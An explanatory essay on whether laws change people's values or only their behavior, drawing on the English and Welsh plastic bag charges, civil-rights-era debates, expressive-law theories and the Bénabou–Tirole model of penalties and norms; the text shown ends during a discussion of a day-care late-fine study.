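# Do Laws Change Public Values or Only Behavior? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Norms

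## What does it mean for a law to change values and not just behavior?

Laws direct behavior, mostly by penalizing some acts and rewarding others. Many people who campaign for laws also hope to change values. They want a ban on racial discrimination, or on smoking in restaurants, to persuade citizens that the act is wrong, so that people would avoid it even where no inspector could catch them. Sociologists, lawyers and psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether laws ever do this. The debate now extends to artificial intelligence, where governments have begun to regulate AI companions (AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support over repeated conversations). Most of those laws date from 2025 and 2026, so there is little direct evidence about them, and the rest has to come from studies of older laws.

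### One small law and what it might change

England's plastic bag charge makes a good first case because researchers measured several of its effects. In October 2015 England began requiring large stores to charge five pence for each single-use plastic bag. Wales had introduced a charge in 2011, Northern Ireland in 2013 and Scotland in 2014.

The most obvious thing a law can change is behavior, meaning what people do. For *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior* (Thomas, Sautkina et al., 2019), two observers stood outside supermarkets in Bristol, England, and Cardiff, Wales, and recorded what shoppers carried out. They did this in the summers of 2015 and 2016, before and after England's charge began. The share of shoppers with a plastic bag fell from 55% to 21% in Bristol, but went from 17% to 18% in Cardiff, where a charge was already four years old. A survey also asked people how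 often they took a bag at the till. People tend to describe themselves as greener than they are, so the observers' counts gave the researchers something to check the answers against.

A fall of that size doesn't show what shoppers were thinking. Some may have resented the five pence, and others may have come to think of the bags as wasteful. To find out, researchers have to measure personal attitudes, meaning what an individual approves or disapproves of on a particular matter. They usually ask a survey question with graded answers, which in this case ranged from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" a five pence charge. Cardiff University, where the research team worked, reported that support in England was 52% before the charge, 60% a month after and 62% after six months. But this question measures attitudes to the charge, not to taking a bag. A shopper can find the charge painless, support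 it, and think no worse of a neighbor who pays for a bag every week. To learn whether people have come to object to taking a bag, researchers have to ask how wrong they think it is.

People also have beliefs about what most others do (descriptive norms) or approve of (injunctive norms), which are together called perceived norms. Researchers measure these by asking people to guess, for example, how many of every hundred people in their town bring their own bags, or how many disapprove of those who don't. They can then compare the guesses with the true figures. The bag charge could easily have changed perceived norms without changing anyone's private opinion, since reusable bags are visible, and one young man told the English interviewers that he had noticed more people carrying them. The English survey did not include a direct question about perceived norms.

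Values are the hardest of the four to change and to measure. A value is a broad, lasting conviction about what is good or right, from which attitudes on many matters follow. A single question cannot capture one, so researchers look for attitudes on several matters that shift together and stay shifted. The English data allow a rough test. Respondents whose support for the bag charge grew also tended to become more favorable to a five pence charge on plastic bottles and on heavily packaged goods, but not to a higher fuel tax, which the researchers presented as a way to reduce emissions. If these respondents had come to care more about the environment in general, their support for the fuel tax should have grown too. The test is imperfect because fuel tax costs households far more than the bag charge does, and some interviewees objected to it for that reason.

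*The Welsh Single-Use Carrier Bag Charge and behavioural spillover* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) used a larger sample, a panel of 17,636 people who answered the same questions in 2009/10 and 2012/13, before and after the Welsh charge began. In the first round, about 47% of people in each of Wales, England and Scotland said they always took their own bag. In the second, 74% did in Wales, compared with 44% in England and 41% in Scotland, neither of which had a charge yet. The panel was also asked whether being green is "not for the majority", which is close to a question about a perceived norm. In England and Scotland, each step up in bringing one's own bag went with a rise of only 0.05 on that question's four-point scale. In Wales the rise was 0.01, so the large change in behavior came with almost no change in wider outlook. The likely reason is that English and Scottish shoppers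 who changed their habits did so by choice, as part of a wider change of outlook, while many Welsh shoppers did so because of the charge.

Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, propose a stricter test for laws that aim to change moral beliefs. Their example is insider trading, the use of secret company information to profit on the stock market. If a ban reduced only the trades it covers, nobody could confidently say that it had changed moral opinion. The case would be stronger if people also gave up similar trades that remained legal, abstained even when certain they wouldn't be caught, or came to see the practice as unfair. Even these signs have other explanations. Traders may avoid the legal trades because they fear being investigated or don't know where the legal line is. Bilz and Nadler still count such cases because, they argue, a change that starts from caution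 or ignorance can become a moral conviction.

### The dispute over folkways

The classic skeptic is the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner. In *Folkways* (1906), he argued that people absorb their group's mores, the customs it treats as right and beyond question, the way they learn to walk, before they can reason about them. Most people therefore will not listen to arguments against them. His example was the American South after the Civil War. Legislators had passed laws to set new terms between Black and white Southerners, and he judged that the only result was proof that "legislation cannot make mores".

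The South was poor proof of Sumner's claim. He described it under slavery as a place where the races lived in "peace and concord", and he took the growing separation of his own day for something like a natural convulsion, although Southern legislatures were then writing segregation into law. He was also less absolute than his reputation suggests, since the same chapter discusses deliberate attempts to change mores, including those in Japan and India. AHA Today (2012), the American Historical Association's blog, pointed out that the slogan most people attach to him, "stateways cannot change folkways", is not his. It had become a cliché by the 1950s, and opponents of federal action used it to justify limited enforcement of school desegregation.

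Sumner's more durable point was that acts of legislation "come out of the mores", a remark the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal quotes in *An American Dilemma*, his 1944 study of American race relations. If that is right, a law and the opinion that matches it will usually appear together, and an observer may mistake which came first.

American courts had used the skeptical view before Sumner published it. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld segregated railway cars and called legislation "powerless to eradicate racial instincts". *Freedom Comes Only from the Law* (Schmidt, 2008) traces how a generation of reformers overturned that assumption in the 1940s and 1950s. Myrdal answered that the theory could not be true in its abstract form, since legislation had brought about similar changes in other countries, though he put more faith in education than in law. The lawyers and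 sociologists who followed him argued that attitudes can follow actions, so people's prejudices will weaken if they are made to work and live together.

Supporters of laws against discrimination did not all claim the same thing. The sociologist Robert MacIver wanted the law to target discrimination, which is behavior, and was content to leave prejudice for later. Will Maslow, a leading advocate of civil rights legislation, held that reducing discrimination would also reduce prejudice. Maslow's side could cite studies of integrated housing, army units and workplaces, which found that people who had close contact with another group were more tolerant of it. Those studies measured attitudes, but tenants who accepted a flat in an integrated block may have been less prejudiced to begin with.

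After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, Southern officials and voters put up years of organized resistance that optimists had not foreseen. Bilz and Nadler report that later skeptics point to the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, who argued in 1991 that the law had abolished official segregation without achieving integration. That is a serious finding about behavior, but it does not settle what happened to prejudice, because where children go to school also depends on where their parents can afford to live.

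The modern debate takes its name from a 1996 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, "On the Expressive Function of Law". The expressive function of a law is the effect it has through what it says or signals, apart from its penalties and rewards. Sunstein was chiefly interested in legal statements that aim to change social norms, and he argued that supporters of such laws should care whether the norms actually change, not just about making the statement. This shifted the debate from principle to evidence. Scholars still disagree about how a law might change minds, but supporting any account requires cases where the law alone changed people's beliefs.

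### Why the evidence is hard to read

Such cases are rare, and the first obstacle is reverse causation, the possibility implied by Sumner's remark that changing opinion produced the law. Bilz and Nadler give two American examples. Employers may discriminate less because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 penalizes it, or Congress may have been able to pass Title VII because employers and voters were already changing. City dwellers may clean up after their dogs because ordinances require it, or cities may have passed the ordinances once residents had come to expect it. Bilz and Nadler think that influence probably runs both ways. Similarly, a small majority in England supported the bag charge before it was introduced.

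New laws also usually coincide with other influences on public values. *Expressive law and social norms*, a 2024 review by Nadler, describes how American drunk-driving laws came alongside growing public awareness of the harm and lobbying by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving. With tobacco, new medical evidence, public concern and regulation each strengthened the other two over decades. In a case like that, there may be no clear answer to how much of the change the law alone caused.

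Researchers can't observe attitudes directly, so they rely on surveys. But once a law has passed, opposition to it can start to sound disreputable, and some respondents will hide theirs. A list experiment can partly correct for this. Half the respondents see a list of, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus the sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without any individual having to admit to it. If open support rises after a law while the list estimate stays flat, the law has probably changed what people think they can respectably say, which is a perceived norm, rather than their personal attitudes.

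Opinion may also be following a trend that would have continued without the law. Suppose two regions, North and South, survey their residents every year on whether a practice is wrong. Agreement grows by 2 percentage points a year in both, for reasons unrelated to any law. North bans the practice at the start of year 3 and South at the start of year 5. The table shows the percentage who agree, first if the bans have no effect on opinion and then if each ban immediately adds 3 points.

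| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, ban has no effect | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
| South, ban has no effect | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| North, ban adds 3 points | 40 | 42 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 53 |
| South, ban adds 3 points | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 41 | 43 |

When the bans have no effect, North's average still rises from 41 in the two years before its ban to 45 in the two years after, entirely because of the trend. An analyst who looks only at North would wrongly credit the ban with those 4 points. South's average also rises by 4 over those years, from 31 to 35, with no ban in force. Subtracting South's rise from North's gives zero, which is the ban's true effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works here even though South began 10 points lower, because the two regions were moving at the same pace.

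If the bans do work, North's average rises by 7 and South's by 4, and subtracting gives the true effect of 3. South's later ban provides a second test. Between years 3–4 and years 5–6, South rises by 7 and North by 4, which gives 3 again. This is why it helps to compare places that adopted a law at different times. A national advertising campaign might coincide with one region's ban, but it is unlikely to produce a jump in each region in the year of that region's own ban.

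The method assumes that, without the law, opinion in the two places would have kept moving in parallel. Reverse causation can break this assumption, since a region may legislate because opinion there has started to move faster. Researchers therefore check the years before the law and distrust the result if the two trends were already diverging. Parallel trends before the law support the assumption but don't prove it, because a single scandal can shift opinion and push a law through within months.

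A less obvious error is to compare a new adopter with an early one that is still changing because of its own law. Suppose each ban adds 3 points in its first year and one more point every year after. When South adopts its ban, North's is still adding points. South's average rises by 7.5 and North's by 6, so the subtraction gives 1.5, although South's ban added an average of 3.5 over those two years. For this reason, careful studies compare a new adopter with places that have not yet adopted the law.

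The English bag study could not isolate the charge's effect on attitudes, because both of its comparison countries already had a charge. Support in Wales and Scotland rose over the same two months, by 0.24 and 0.19 on the five-point scale, though their own laws had not changed. News about the English charge may have spread across the borders, or opinion may have been moving throughout Britain. Support did change differently in the three countries, so the charge may well have increased it in England, but the rise of 8 percentage points in the charge's first month is better read as an upper limit on that effect than as an estimate of it. The evidence on behavior is much stronger, since bag use fell sharply in Bristol while it stayed flat in Cardiff.

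The bag charge Wales introduced in 2011 allows a better comparison, because England had no charge then. Poortinga, Whitmarsh and Suffolk (2013), in *The introduction of a single-use carrier bag charge in Wales*, interviewed separate samples of about 500 people in each country before and after the charge began. The use of people's own bags grew in both countries, but far more in Wales. Data from Wales alone would have overstated the charge's effect, because use also grew in England without one.

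Randomized experiments avoid these problems by randomly choosing who learns about a law. A researcher tells half the participants that an act is illegal, tells the other half nothing or the opposite, and compares their judgments. Since the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, a trend or campaign can't explain a gap between them. But the participants' exposure to the law is narrow. They read a few sentences about it and answer minutes later, whereas people in Wales had lived with their bag charge for four years when observers counted bags in Cardiff.

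## How could a law change what people think, apart from its penalties?

A law that no official enforces can still influence people. They may draw conclusions from the fact that it passed, use it to predict what others will do, or change their minds after living with it. Scholars have proposed five main ways this could happen. Some could change personal attitudes, while others would change only perceived norms, so that people adjust to what they think others expect but keep their own opinions.

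### Learning what other people approve of

The American legal scholar Richard McAdams argued in 2000 that a law is evidence of public opinion. Legislators who want to keep their seats tend to pass laws that voters favor, so a citizen who learns of a ban can infer that most people disapprove of the banned act. Since people want others to think well of them, some will then avoid the act even if nobody enforces the ban.

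In the 2017 article *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, Nadler uses seat belts to explain how a law could change what people think. When legislators make belts compulsory, citizens can infer that the legislators have seen evidence that driving without one is dangerous, and that other people may think less of a driver who doesn't buckle up. People who already favored belts learn that others agree with them. In this way a law could end pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people misjudge what most others privately think.

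A law could change personal attitudes if people infer from it that a habit is dangerous, because someone who learns that a habit kills people may come to disapprove of it. Inferring that the public disapproves of the habit changes only the perceived norm. A driver can conclude that the neighbors would disapprove of not wearing a seat belt, buckle up, and still think the rule is silly.

Citizens won't infer from a law that the public supports what it requires if they think a lobby or a remote elite wrote it. Bilz and Nadler (2014), in *Law, Moral Attitudes, and Behavioral Change*, therefore expect a referendum to persuade more people than a statute, and a statute more than a court ruling. They found almost no research that tested this directly, and studies of US Supreme Court decisions gave mixed results.

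People may also care less about what most people think than about what the people important to them think. In Turkey, which requires seat belts, people who thought that those important to them approved of wearing belts were more likely to wear them, while people who believed that belts save lives were not. Nadler makes the same point about American parents who refuse vaccines. They include affluent, educated parents in Malibu, California, and low-income parents in the rural Midwest, and in both groups refusal is socially acceptable. These parents learn little from a vaccination law about the views of the people whose approval they want.

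### Settling what everyone will do

McAdams describes another route in his 2015 book *The Expressive Powers of Law*. Sometimes people mainly need to know which rule everyone else will follow. Two drivers who reach a crossing both care more about avoiding a collision than about going first. A stop sign lets each predict what the other will do, so both have reason to obey it even with no police officer in sight. Game theorists call such a signal a focal point.

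McAdams applies this to conflicts too. A "No Smoking" sign gives nonsmokers the confidence to object, and smokers who expect objections hold back. *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998), by the economist Robert Cooter, explains why behavior can then change suddenly. It considers cases where upholding a norm becomes easier as more people uphold it. Complaining to a smoker, for example, is less risky when fewer people in the room smoke.

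Cooter's *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (2000) gives an example in which obedience to a norm settles at either zero or 50% of citizens. If fewer than 20% obey, some of them find obeying too burdensome and stop, which makes it harder for the rest, until no one obeys. If more than 20% obey, obeying becomes easier and others join in, until half obey. The outcome therefore depends on how many others people expect to obey. A law that persuades 25% of citizens to start obeying will lead to half of them obeying without any fines, while one that persuades only 15% will end with none obeying.

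Cooter gives a real example from Berkeley, California, where the council required dog owners to clean up after their pets. The sidewalks became much cleaner even though officials never issued a citation, and he thinks residents had become more willing to complain. He doesn't compare Berkeley with towns that had no such ordinance, so he can't rule out that opinion in Berkeley was already changing.

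Cooter says a law can do all this without changing individual values, by changing what people believe others do. This also seems to depend on attitudes people already hold. "No smoking" signs stopped people from smoking in American airports, but people in France often ignored similar rules. Cooter thinks this is because Americans had more fully accepted the norm against smoking. If he is right, the signs let many Americans act on an attitude they already held.

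### Changing what an act says about a person

In 1995 the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig drew attention to social meaning, which is what people infer about a person from an act. *Can Laws Send the Right Message* (Roy, 2025) retells one of his examples, dueling. A man who refused a duel looked like a coward. Once the law prohibited duels, people could also attribute a refusal to respect for the law, so men who already disliked the custom could decline without disgrace.

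Roy's modern parallel is South Korea's 2015 anti-graft law, which limited acceptable gifts to 50,000 won, or about $45. Koreans had long given teachers, officials and clients lavish gifts as a sign of respect. The law let them stop without seeming ungrateful, and spending on gifts soon fell, even though inspectors can't easily see what people hand over in private.

A law can give people an excuse to abandon a custom, but the excuse only helps if others accept it. In the 1960s, India outlawed dowry, the money and gifts that a bride's family gives the groom's. Roy reports little change in the custom six decades later, despite its high cost to brides' families. A bride's family that cites the law as a reason not to pay presumably still has to find a groom whose parents will accept that reason.

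Excuses also leave private opinion unchanged. A law would change personal attitudes only if it changed the moral category people put an act in. Bilz and Nadler think this happened with sexual harassment in the United States. In 2012 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled against a dental hygienist whose boss had fired her because he found her attractive and his wife was jealous. The ruling followed settled law, but commentators across the country ridiculed it, and the right-leaning *Chicago Tribune* called her boss "a creep and a boor".

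The outrage meets one of the tests that Bilz and Nadler proposed in 2009, since people condemned an act that was still legal. It is good evidence that moral expectations at work had changed since the 1960s, but weaker evidence that the law changed them, because feminists had campaigned against harassment over the same decades and newspaper commentators are not a representative sample of the public.

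### Accepting the obligation as one's own

Cooter's account of internalization is the only one of the five whose central claim is that people's values change. For Cooter, people have internalized a norm when they will give something up to uphold it without expecting to gain. A dog owner who cleans up on an empty street at night has probably internalized the norm.

He then asks why a self-interested person would acquire such a commitment. He answers that others can partly see a person's character and offer honest people better jobs and deals. A law can raise the rewards of good character until changing one's character is worthwhile. His main example is contract law, which the invented sums below illustrate.

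| | Honest person earns now | Honest person earns later | Dishonest person earns now | Dishonest person earns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contract law | 10 | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| With contract law | 15 | 15 | 18 | 4 |

Everyone earns more in total with contract law, because people are willing to make more deals. Cooter treats a dishonest person as an impatient one. Suppose this person values later money at half its amount. Without contract law, honesty is worth 15 to them and dishonesty 16.5, so they have no reason to reform. With contract law, honesty is worth 22.5 and dishonesty 20. A patient person, who values later money in full, prefers honesty in both cases. Contract law therefore lets an impatient, dishonest person become patient and honest and be better off by both the old preferences and the new ones, which Cooter calls a "Pareto self-improvement".

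Penalties matter in Cooter's argument because courts make cheating less profitable, but the belief in honesty could outlast them. The argument's weak point is that a person might earn the higher sums just by behaving honestly, without any inner change. It therefore requires other people to recognize a person's character, not just their conduct. Cooter admits that they do so imperfectly, and he leaves open how adults change their character.

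In *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?*, Cooter also concludes that the state can express values and deter wrongdoing more easily than it can lead citizens to internalize those values, because officials don't know most citizens well enough to reward good character, while families, friends and colleagues do. He recommends aligning law with morality, so that people who teach each other ordinary decency also teach each other to obey the law. On this view, a law's influence comes mostly from values people already hold.

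Internalization is also hard to detect. In Cooter's 2000 example, adding a fine lowers the tipping point from 20% to about 15% and raises the stable level of obedience from 50% to about 65%. He drew stronger internalization as having exactly the same effect. So an observer who only counted how many people obeyed couldn't tell whether they feared the fine or believed in the norm.

### Acting first and agreeing later

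A law can also make people change their behavior first, and their opinions may then change to match. Psychologists have two well-known explanations for this. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their conduct clashes with their opinions, and may change their opinions to relieve the discomfort. According to self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do.

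Bilz and Nadler's example is Charlotte, North Carolina, where in 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the busing of children to integrate schools. A 1979 study by Maniloff found that attitudes to busing softened there, but not because the Court had persuaded anyone. Parents had expected the school system to collapse, but they sent their children to integrated schools and it did not. Bilz and Nadler attribute the change to cognitive dissonance, but the parents could equally have just learned that their prediction was wrong.

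The two explanations make different predictions about whether compulsion changes minds. Even a forced experience can correct a false fear. Dissonance is much weaker under compulsion, because people who are ordered to do something can explain their behavior by the order and don't need to change their minds. A strict law may therefore get more compliance but less agreement. The Welsh bag charge fits this pattern, since shoppers' habits changed far more than their views.

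Gentler laws make it easier for people to feel that they chose the behavior. Many cities began collecting recycling at the curb around the 1990s, and far more people recycled, even where recycling was voluntary. Bilz and Nadler report that people who see themselves as voluntary recyclers come to value recycling. In Italy, employees who give blood can take a paid day off, which leads them to give about one extra time a year. Donors who leave employment lose the day off but give almost as often as before. They may have come to see donating as a duty or may have kept the habit, and a count of donations can't show which.

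Compulsion can still affect onlookers. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1995 that people who see widespread compliance eventually assume that others comply because they want to. People can therefore come to see a norm in behavior that began entirely as obedience.

### What a law needs before it can persuade

Most of these routes assume that people know the law. Roy argues they often don't. In a 2008 German survey, fewer than half of respondents knew of a comprehensive workplace harassment policy from two years earlier. British employees who said they knew the law on sexual harassment filled in its details from their own beliefs and what they saw at work. In India, the more violence women saw in their homes and communities, the less likely they were to think the law punished it. The British employees and Indian women used the local norm as evidence of the law, which is the reverse of what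 McAdams describes.

Roy's evidence applies most strongly to laws that people rarely encounter. A shopper learns about a bag charge at the till, and a diner can get used to smoke-free restaurants without hearing of the statute. Laws can change what people think through everyday practice even if those people don't know the law, as long as somebody complies.

People must also accept the lawmaker as a credible source. Bilz and Nadler give the example of the many American towns that declared themselves nuclear-free zones. Few residents would look to a city council for guidance on disarmament, and when Iowa City set a $500 fine for bringing in a nuclear warhead, a local columnist mocked the ordinance. Lawmakers can also lose credibility. Bilz and Nadler suggest that by the time of the busing decision, the Supreme Court had lost its public goodwill through a decade of unpopular rulings about criminal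 defendants.

Lessig's route also requires that people generally respect the law. "It's illegal" doesn't work as an excuse among people who see no duty to obey, and Roy cites research in three Philadelphia neighborhoods where residents reported no such duty. Roy also warns that an unenforced law can weaken the influence of the next one, because people who see it broken openly learn that lawbreaking is normal and that the state isn't serious.

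Roy concludes that a law's message changes behavior only where no strong custom exists, the rule is clear, and people expect compliance. Those conditions held during France's first COVID-19 lockdown. When the second restrictions came months later, people had formed their own expectations and more of them resisted.

### Three objections

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubted that law has much influence without force. In *The Force of Law* (2015) he argued that people do what they want, or what they think is right, unless something outside them prevents it. He found no evidence that people willingly set aside their own moral judgment when they think the law is mistaken. He also counted obeying out of fear of neighbors' disapproval as coercion, in which private citizens enforce the law for the state.

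Nadler agrees with him about cases where the law conflicts with strong convictions. A doctor who believes in assisted dying but refuses to help a patient where it is illegal is most likely avoiding punishment. But people have strong convictions about only a few of the matters that law governs. Someone who wonders whether a freelancer needs a business license usually wants to do things properly. She adds that if fear of disapproval counts as coercion, nearly all of social life is coercive and the word loses its meaning. Rasmusen, an economist who reviewed Schauer's and McAdams's books together, concluded that coercion seems to dominate but that a considerable part of law serves other purposes, including coordination and information.

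Part of this dispute is about whether to call expected disapproval coercion. Either way, a law that makes people expect disapproval has changed a perceived norm. Schauer's point about moral judgment is more serious, because it gives reason to doubt that people will drop a firm conviction just because legislators disagree. It has little bearing on people with no settled view, whose responses researchers can test in experiments.

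In *Expressive theories of law* (2000), Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, attacked a different claim, which some colleagues held, that a law's meaning helps determine whether the law is right or wrong. Richard Pildes, for instance, had defended a Supreme Court decision that went against a strangely shaped voting district drawn to increase Black voting strength. He argued that the shape sent a harmful message about race even if no voter lost any influence. Adler answered that the linguistic meaning of an official act has no such basic moral importance.

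That critique does not apply to the five routes, because they concern a law's effects. In *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler excluded theories about law's cultural impact from his critique. His distinction between what a law expresses and what effects it has is still useful, because a legislature can clearly express disapproval without changing anyone's opinion.

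Nadler thinks general claims about how "law" works, whether through coercion or legitimacy, are hard to prove and not very informative. Stop signs, business licenses and gun laws influence people differently, and much depends on the groups people belong to. Many American voters resisted taxes on sugary drinks because they resented officials who tried to influence what they drank. In 2016 Philadelphia became the first major US city to pass such a tax, after its mayor avoided the subject of health and instead promised money for preschools and parks. The council even extended the tax to diet drinks.

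An account that depends this much on context could be made to fit any result after the fact. Bilz and Nadler reduce this risk by stating in advance which conditions matter, such as whether the attitude is part of a group's identity and whether the public is already divided. Gun control is the clearest case where they predict that law will fail to change attitudes. American gun laws have tightened and loosened over the past century, yet polls since the 1930s have consistently found that about three-quarters of Americans support limited measures such as registration.

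## When does a penalty strengthen a norm, and when does it weaken one?

A penalty gives people a reason to comply, but it can also change what others think of those who do and those who don't. A small fine can add to the shame of breaking a rule that almost everyone obeys, while paying people for a rare good deed can make them look less generous. In *Laws and Norms* (2025), the economists Bénabou and Tirole worked out when each effect occurs and gave a mathematical form to McAdams's idea that citizens treat a law as evidence of public opinion.

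### Honor, stigma and the cutoff

In their model, each person either complies with a rule or doesn't. A person complies if

v·e − c + y + Δ(v*) ≥ 0

- v is how much the person cares about doing right. It differs between people, and others can't see it.
- e is the weight that this concern carries for the act in question. It grows with the harm that breaking the rule does, as long as people care about consequences and not just about feeling virtuous.
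- c is what complying costs the person in money, time or effort.
- y is the penalty that the person avoids by complying, or the reward for doing so.
- Δ(v*) is the esteem at stake, meaning how much better others think of someone who complies than of someone who doesn't.

The cutoff, v*, is the v of a person who is exactly undecided about whether to comply. Everyone above it complies and everyone below it doesn't. Others see only what a person did, so they judge each person by the average v of everyone who made the same choice. This gives honor to those who comply and stigma to those who don't. Δ(v*) is the gap between the two averages, multiplied by an image weight for how much people care about their reputation.

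When more people comply, the average concern for doing right falls both among those who comply and among those who don't. The newcomers care less than the people who complied before them, so complying earns less honor. The people who still refuse are those who care least, so refusing carries more stigma. If most people care a moderate amount about doing right, which effect is stronger depends on how common compliance is. Nearly everyone refrains from mistreating their spouse, so the change in stigma is the stronger effect, and each additional person who complies increases the pressure on the rest. Few people give a kidney to a stranger, so the change in honor is stronger, and the pressure shrinks as more people donate. The pressure is weakest where about half of people comply, because the choice then reveals little about anyone.

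The social multiplier, 1/(e + Δ′), measures how far the cutoff falls for each small unit of penalty. Δ′ is the rate at which the esteem at stake changes as the cutoff rises. When the behavior is common, Δ′ is negative, so the multiplier is larger than 1/e and social pressure adds to the penalty's effect. When the behavior is rare, Δ′ is positive, and social pressure offsets part of the penalty's effect.

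### A worked example

Suppose v runs from 0 to 1 with density 2v, so higher values are more common and the share of people below any value is that value squared. Let e and the image weight both be 1, and let c be 17/18, or about 0.944. Honor is then 2(1 + v* + v*²)/(3(1 + v*)), stigma is 2v*/3, and the gap between them is Δ(v*) = 2/(3(1 + v*)).

Without a penalty the cutoff is 0.50, because 0.50 − 0.944 + 0.444 = 0. A quarter of people fall below it, so the other 75% comply. The table shows what happens when the government introduces a penalty of 0.10. The figures are rounded, and a lower stigma number means a worse reputation.

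| | Cutoff | Honor | Stigma | Esteem at stake | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.500 | 0.778 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 75% |
| Penalty, if esteem stayed fixed | 0.400 | 0.778 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 84% |
| Penalty, once esteem adjusts | 0.351 | 0.727 | 0.234 | 0.493 | 88% |
| Penalty, and people think others' v is 0.10 lower | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.233 | 0.444 | 84% |

The penalty alone leaves someone with a v of 0.37 just short of complying, at 0.37 − 0.944 + 0.10 + 0.444 = −0.03. But as other people start to comply, refusing looks worse. Once the esteem at stake has grown to 0.493, the total is about +0.02 and this person complies too. The multiplier is 1.42 at the original cutoff and grows as the cutoff falls, so a penalty of 0.10 lowers the cutoff by 0.149.

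In the last row, people also take the penalty as a sign that others are less decent than they had thought. If they think v is 0.10 lower throughout the population, the esteem at stake at a cutoff of 0.40 is 0.444, the same as it was at 0.50. The penalty still lowers the cutoff, but people's lower opinion of each other cancels the extra effect of stigma. Compliance is 84% only if that opinion is mistaken. If v really is 0.10 lower, compliance is 75%, the same as without the penalty.

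When the density is 2v, so that most people care a lot, social pressure always amplifies the effect of a penalty. If the distribution is reversed, so that most people care little, social pressure weakens the effect instead. At the same cost, 25% of people do the good deed. A reward of 0.10 would raise that to 36% if esteem stayed fixed, but it raises it to only 33% because the deed earns less esteem as more people do it.

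Bénabou and Tirole cite a Chinese study by Jia and Persson that fits the idea of a multiplier. When a man from the Han majority married a woman from a minority, the couple usually registered their child as Han. As the government gradually introduced benefits for minority children, the share of couples who broke with this custom grew most where it had been strongest, as the model predicts for a norm that nearly everyone follows.

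### Soft law and tough law

In the example, the government and its citizens start with the same information. But a tax office knows better than any taxpayer how many people cheat, and a health ministry may know more about the harm a chemical does, so citizens can learn from the size of a penalty. Bénabou and Tirole ask whether lawmakers should therefore set it higher or lower than they would if everyone were fully informed.

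If people infer from a law how willing others are to do right, and the behavior it encourages is already common, lawmakers should soften the law. A government whose citizens are mostly honest can rely on stigma and needs only a light penalty, so citizens take a light penalty to mean that only disreputable people break the rule, and a heavy one to mean that cheating is widespread. Sending the better message is worth a small loss of deterrence. Citizens can believe it because governments don't all gain equally from sending it. For example, cutting a reward for good behavior saves the most money where the most people collect it, which is where people are already willing.

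If people judge how harmful an act is by how the law treats it, lawmakers should toughen the law. More harm justifies a heavier penalty, so citizens take a heavy penalty as evidence of harm, and those who care about consequences try harder to avoid causing it.

Both results depend on incentives being costly to society, as prisons and subsidies are. If they cost nothing, lawmakers could choose the penalty that produces the compliance they want, with no need to influence beliefs. A harder problem for lawmakers is that Bénabou and Tirole consider one unknown at a time. People may infer from a long sentence for drunk driving both that drunk driving is dangerous and that many drivers do it, and the two results then imply conflicting advice.

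Lawmakers cannot convey some kinds of information through a law. Every government would like citizens to believe that their neighbors are watching closely, and would set a low penalty to suggest it. But a government whose citizens pay no attention to each other could set the same penalty just as easily, so people learn nothing from it. Lawmakers also cannot reveal how generous people are through the incentive alone when the deed in question is rare. They would want generosity to seem scarce, since that raises the honor of acting, and would offer a small reward to suggest it. But small rewards save the most money where generous people are plentiful, so citizens have no reason to believe the suggestion. For the same reason, a law cannot fully reveal how burdensome it is to follow a common norm.

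Announcements about compliance also have a credibility problem, because officials prefer to publicize good news and withhold bad news. Citizens who understand this will take silence as bad news.

Laboratory games suggest that people do read penalties this way. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which players could contribute to a common fund. A penalty too mild to deter selfish players had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but it significantly raised contributions when the players voted for it, because the votes led them to expect more from each other. This partly supports Bilz and Nadler's guess that a referendum persuades more people than a statute. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele found the opposite effect in a game for pairs. When a third party who had seen the previous round chose to introduce sanctions, players who had worked hard concluded that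 their partners had not and reduced their own effort.

### Can an incentive make people behave worse?

Crowding out occurs when introducing a penalty or payment weakens a moral or social motive. In Bénabou and Tirole's basic model, crowding out is at most partial, so a penalty never reduces compliance overall. A penalty can do so only if people differ in greed as well as in public spirit. Bénabou (2017), in the Paris lecture series *Lois et Normes*, explained that onlookers can't tell whether a person did a rewarded good deed out of kindness or for the money. If people care enough about their image, a larger reward can then reduce good deeds over some range of rewards.

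Such reversals seem uncommon with rewards. Bénabou summarized large studies of blood donation in the United States, Argentina and Italy, where donors were offered T-shirts, gift cards or a day off work. Of the 19 incentives, 18 raised donations, and the quality of the blood did not suffer.

In the best-known example of a penalty backfiring, a fine for late pickup at day-care centers led more parents to come late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began to charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, when a parent was more than ten minutes late. Late pickups in these centers averaged 8 a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the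 four centers without a fine, the average went from 10 to about 8.

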